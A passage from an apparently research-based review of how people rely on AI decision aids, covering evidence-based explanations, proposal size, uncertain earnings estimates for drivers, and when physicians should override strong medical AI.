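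His alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. He argues that experts already work this way, narrowing down the options by intuition and then looking for evidence on each. A recommendation can fix their attention on one option too early. He intends the method for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently, have time to explore and are accountable for. It would suit a specialist with a puzzling patient better than a general practitioner who is running late.

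Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. They calculated how far each feature of a house supported a low, medium or high price:

weight of evidence = log [chance of the feature if the option is right / chance of the feature if it is wrong]

Suppose new houses are three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, and poor locations are half as common. The natural logarithms of these ratios give being new a weight of 1.1 in favour of a high price and a poor location a weight of 0.7 against it. If the features are independent, a house with both has a total weight of 0.4, which multiplies the odds of a high price by 3 × 0.5, or 1.5.

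The experiment had 302 participants, who each judged 12 houses. The model was wrong about six of them.

| | Recommendation with its evidence | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with a right prediction | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

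Showing people evidence on every price made them much less likely to agree with wrong predictions and took about the same time, but it also made them reject somewhat more correct ones. It improved their Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates (lower is better), from 0.29 to 0.27. Hiding the recommendation without showing evidence on the other prices didn't improve the score in this way, probably because people couldn't tell which price the evidence supported.

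The evidence came from the same model as the recommendation, so it could mislead people in the same way. In a second study, 95 people explained their choices in writing. For one house that had sold for a high price, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone chose medium. Although the design withheld the model's recommendation, people could usually work it out by adding up the weights.

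### Proposals that are easy to judge

Some aids propose changes to work in progress, such as a new paragraph or a rewritten piece of software. A sweeping change may be the best one in principle but too difficult for the user to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, built a model of a boundedly rational user who weighs the value of a proposal against the difficulty of judging it:

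log odds of accepting = *κ* × (gain in value − *ρ* × difficulty of judging)

Here *ρ* is how strongly difficulty deters this user, and *κ* is how consistently she responds to the balance between a change's value and the difficulty of judging it. Suppose that *κ* is 1, *ρ* is 0.5, a change of size *d* has value *d*, and the difficulty of judging it is *d*².

| Size of change | Gain | Difficulty × *ρ* | Chance that she accepts |
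|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% |

A user may refuse a proposal because she can't judge it, rather than because it is bad. In that case, the aid should propose a smaller step. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposals that reveal most about how strongly difficulty deters a user are ones she would probably refuse. An aid that sought only acceptance would never learn how sensitive she is to difficulty.

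Their planning program takes into account both what the user is likely to accept now and how her response would inform the next proposal. In simulations where judging was difficult, it reached the user's preferred goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best program that planned only one step ahead. When judging was easier, planning further ahead brought no benefit.

Zhu and colleagues tested only simulated users, which followed the same equation the program used to predict them. Real users might also resent proposals that an aid makes partly to see how they react. The work still usefully corrects the usual aim of offering the best possible proposal, since a person can't sensibly accept a proposal she can't judge.

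### Uncertain estimates over a working week

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and had little effect on anyone's income. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 American ride and delivery drivers a tool that suggested when to work and estimated what they would earn. It based the estimates on other drivers' earnings in the same city at the same hours. The drivers used the tool for seven days and chose whether to follow its suggestions.

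All of them saw hourly estimates and a total. One group saw an average figure for the week, and a second saw one for each day. A third group saw a range for the week, from a bad week to a good one. The last group saw the same range with more cautious wording, which described what a driver following the schedule would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

Drivers who saw a plain range trusted the tool more at the start than those who saw a single weekly figure (4.2 compared with 3.3 out of 5). But drivers who saw daily figures or a cautiously worded range relied on it more during the week, though they reported no more trust. Chen and colleagues counted a driver as relying on the tool if she planned to use it at least as much the next day and completed the next day's survey. In their model, a driver who had earned less than she expected and less than the tool predicted had a 32%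 chance of relying on the tool with the single weekly figure, compared with about 60% with daily figures or the cautiously worded range.

Drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated were 21 percentage points more likely to rely on it than equally trusting drivers who felt they had earned less. An extra point of trust added only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This fits the calculation view, although drivers who earned more than the estimate may have been in a better mood.

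The measure of reliance is also a weakness. Only 33 drivers completed all seven days, and the study counted anyone who dropped out as having stopped relying on the tool, even if they were only tired of the surveys. Interviews showed that drivers interpreted the same range differently. Some treated the top as their target, and one lost trust because he thought the bottom was too low to be believable.

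### When overriding a strong aid still pays

Designs that make people question advice are most useful when the advice is often wrong. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared an AI system with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI scored 83%, while physicians who could consult reference materials scored 36%.

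The gap depends partly on what physicians are allowed to use. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the system solved up to 85% of the journal's cases. The doctors in that comparison solved 19.9%, but they had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack notes in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The 2026 comparison was fairer to physicians, and the AI still did far better.

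But a gap in average accuracy doesn't show who is right about a particular patient. Suppose that in 80 out of 100 cases the AI is right 90% of the time and the physician 40%. In the other 20, perhaps those where it helps to examine the patient in person, the AI is right 40% of the time and the physician 75%. Overall, the AI is still right 80% of the time and the physician 47%, but following the AI on the 80 cases and the physician on the 20 would give 87%. The published averages don't show whether such a group of cases exists or how a physician could recognise it.

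Without a known group, she has to rely on some sign that this case is an exception. If *a* is the aid's accuracy, *h* is hers and their errors are independent, overriding pays only if

(chance of the sign when only she is right) / (chance of the sign when only the aid is right) > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*h* / (1 − *h*)]

For a physician who is right 47% of the time:

| Aid's accuracy | Only the aid is right | Only the physician is right | The sign must be at least this many times likelier when only she is right |
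|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% of cases | 19% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 42% of cases | 9% | 4.5 |
| 95% | 50% of cases | 2% | 21 |

A vague feeling that a strong aid has missed something isn't enough reason for a clinician to override it, because she will often have that feeling when the aid is right. Learning that somebody entered another patient's blood test probably is enough, and a finding from the physical examination that she couldn't enter into the software may be. She may also override the aid's recommendation without doubting its diagnosis, because the patient doesn't want the treatment or because missing a disease would be far worse than an unnecessary test.

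Adding friction to every case becomes harder to justify as aids improve. If forcing people to think always had the effects seen in the meal experiment, it would raise accuracy only where the aid was wrong more than about 21% of the time. The house-price results give a threshold of about 24% for showing evidence on every option, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price. With an aid that was right 95% of the time, showing this evidence would stop people from agreeing with about one wrong prediction in every 100 cases and make them reject about six right ones. These thresholds are rough, and effects measured with weak aids may not carry over to strong ones. Even so, designers of strong aids should probably save pauses and counter-evidence for cases with a specific reason for doubt.

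### Matching remedies to causes

Before choosing a remedy, a designer needs to know why people rely on the aid badly. Guo and colleagues' method can help with this. If users follow the aid about as often as they should but on the wrong cases, making them generally more or less trusting will achieve little, and they need something that helps them tell the cases apart. The table lists the most likely causes:

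| Cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes too much effort | an explanation that people can check quickly | tested in mazes and factory inspection; doesn't work for every task |
| People accept advice without thinking | have them answer first, wait or ask for the advice | tested, with mixed results |
| People don't know how accurate the aid is | outcome feedback and honest accuracy labels | tested |
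| People misjudge whether they or the aid is likelier to be right | estimate both and change the order of the task | tested once, on income predictions |
| Trust is too low or too high for the aid's accuracy | supporting reasons when it is low, counter-reasons or pauses when it is high | tested in small experiments that adjusted to trust alone; comparing trust with accuracy is inferred |
| People fix on one option too early | evidence for and against every option | tested with a model that was wrong half the time |
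| The user knows something the aid doesn't | show which inputs the aid used | tested on sales forecasts |
| The proposal is too large to judge | propose smaller steps | simulated only |
| Following the aid makes people look less skilled | hide the aid's forecast from their manager | inferred from a model |
| People overrule a strong aid too often | ask for a specific reason before they override it | inferred |
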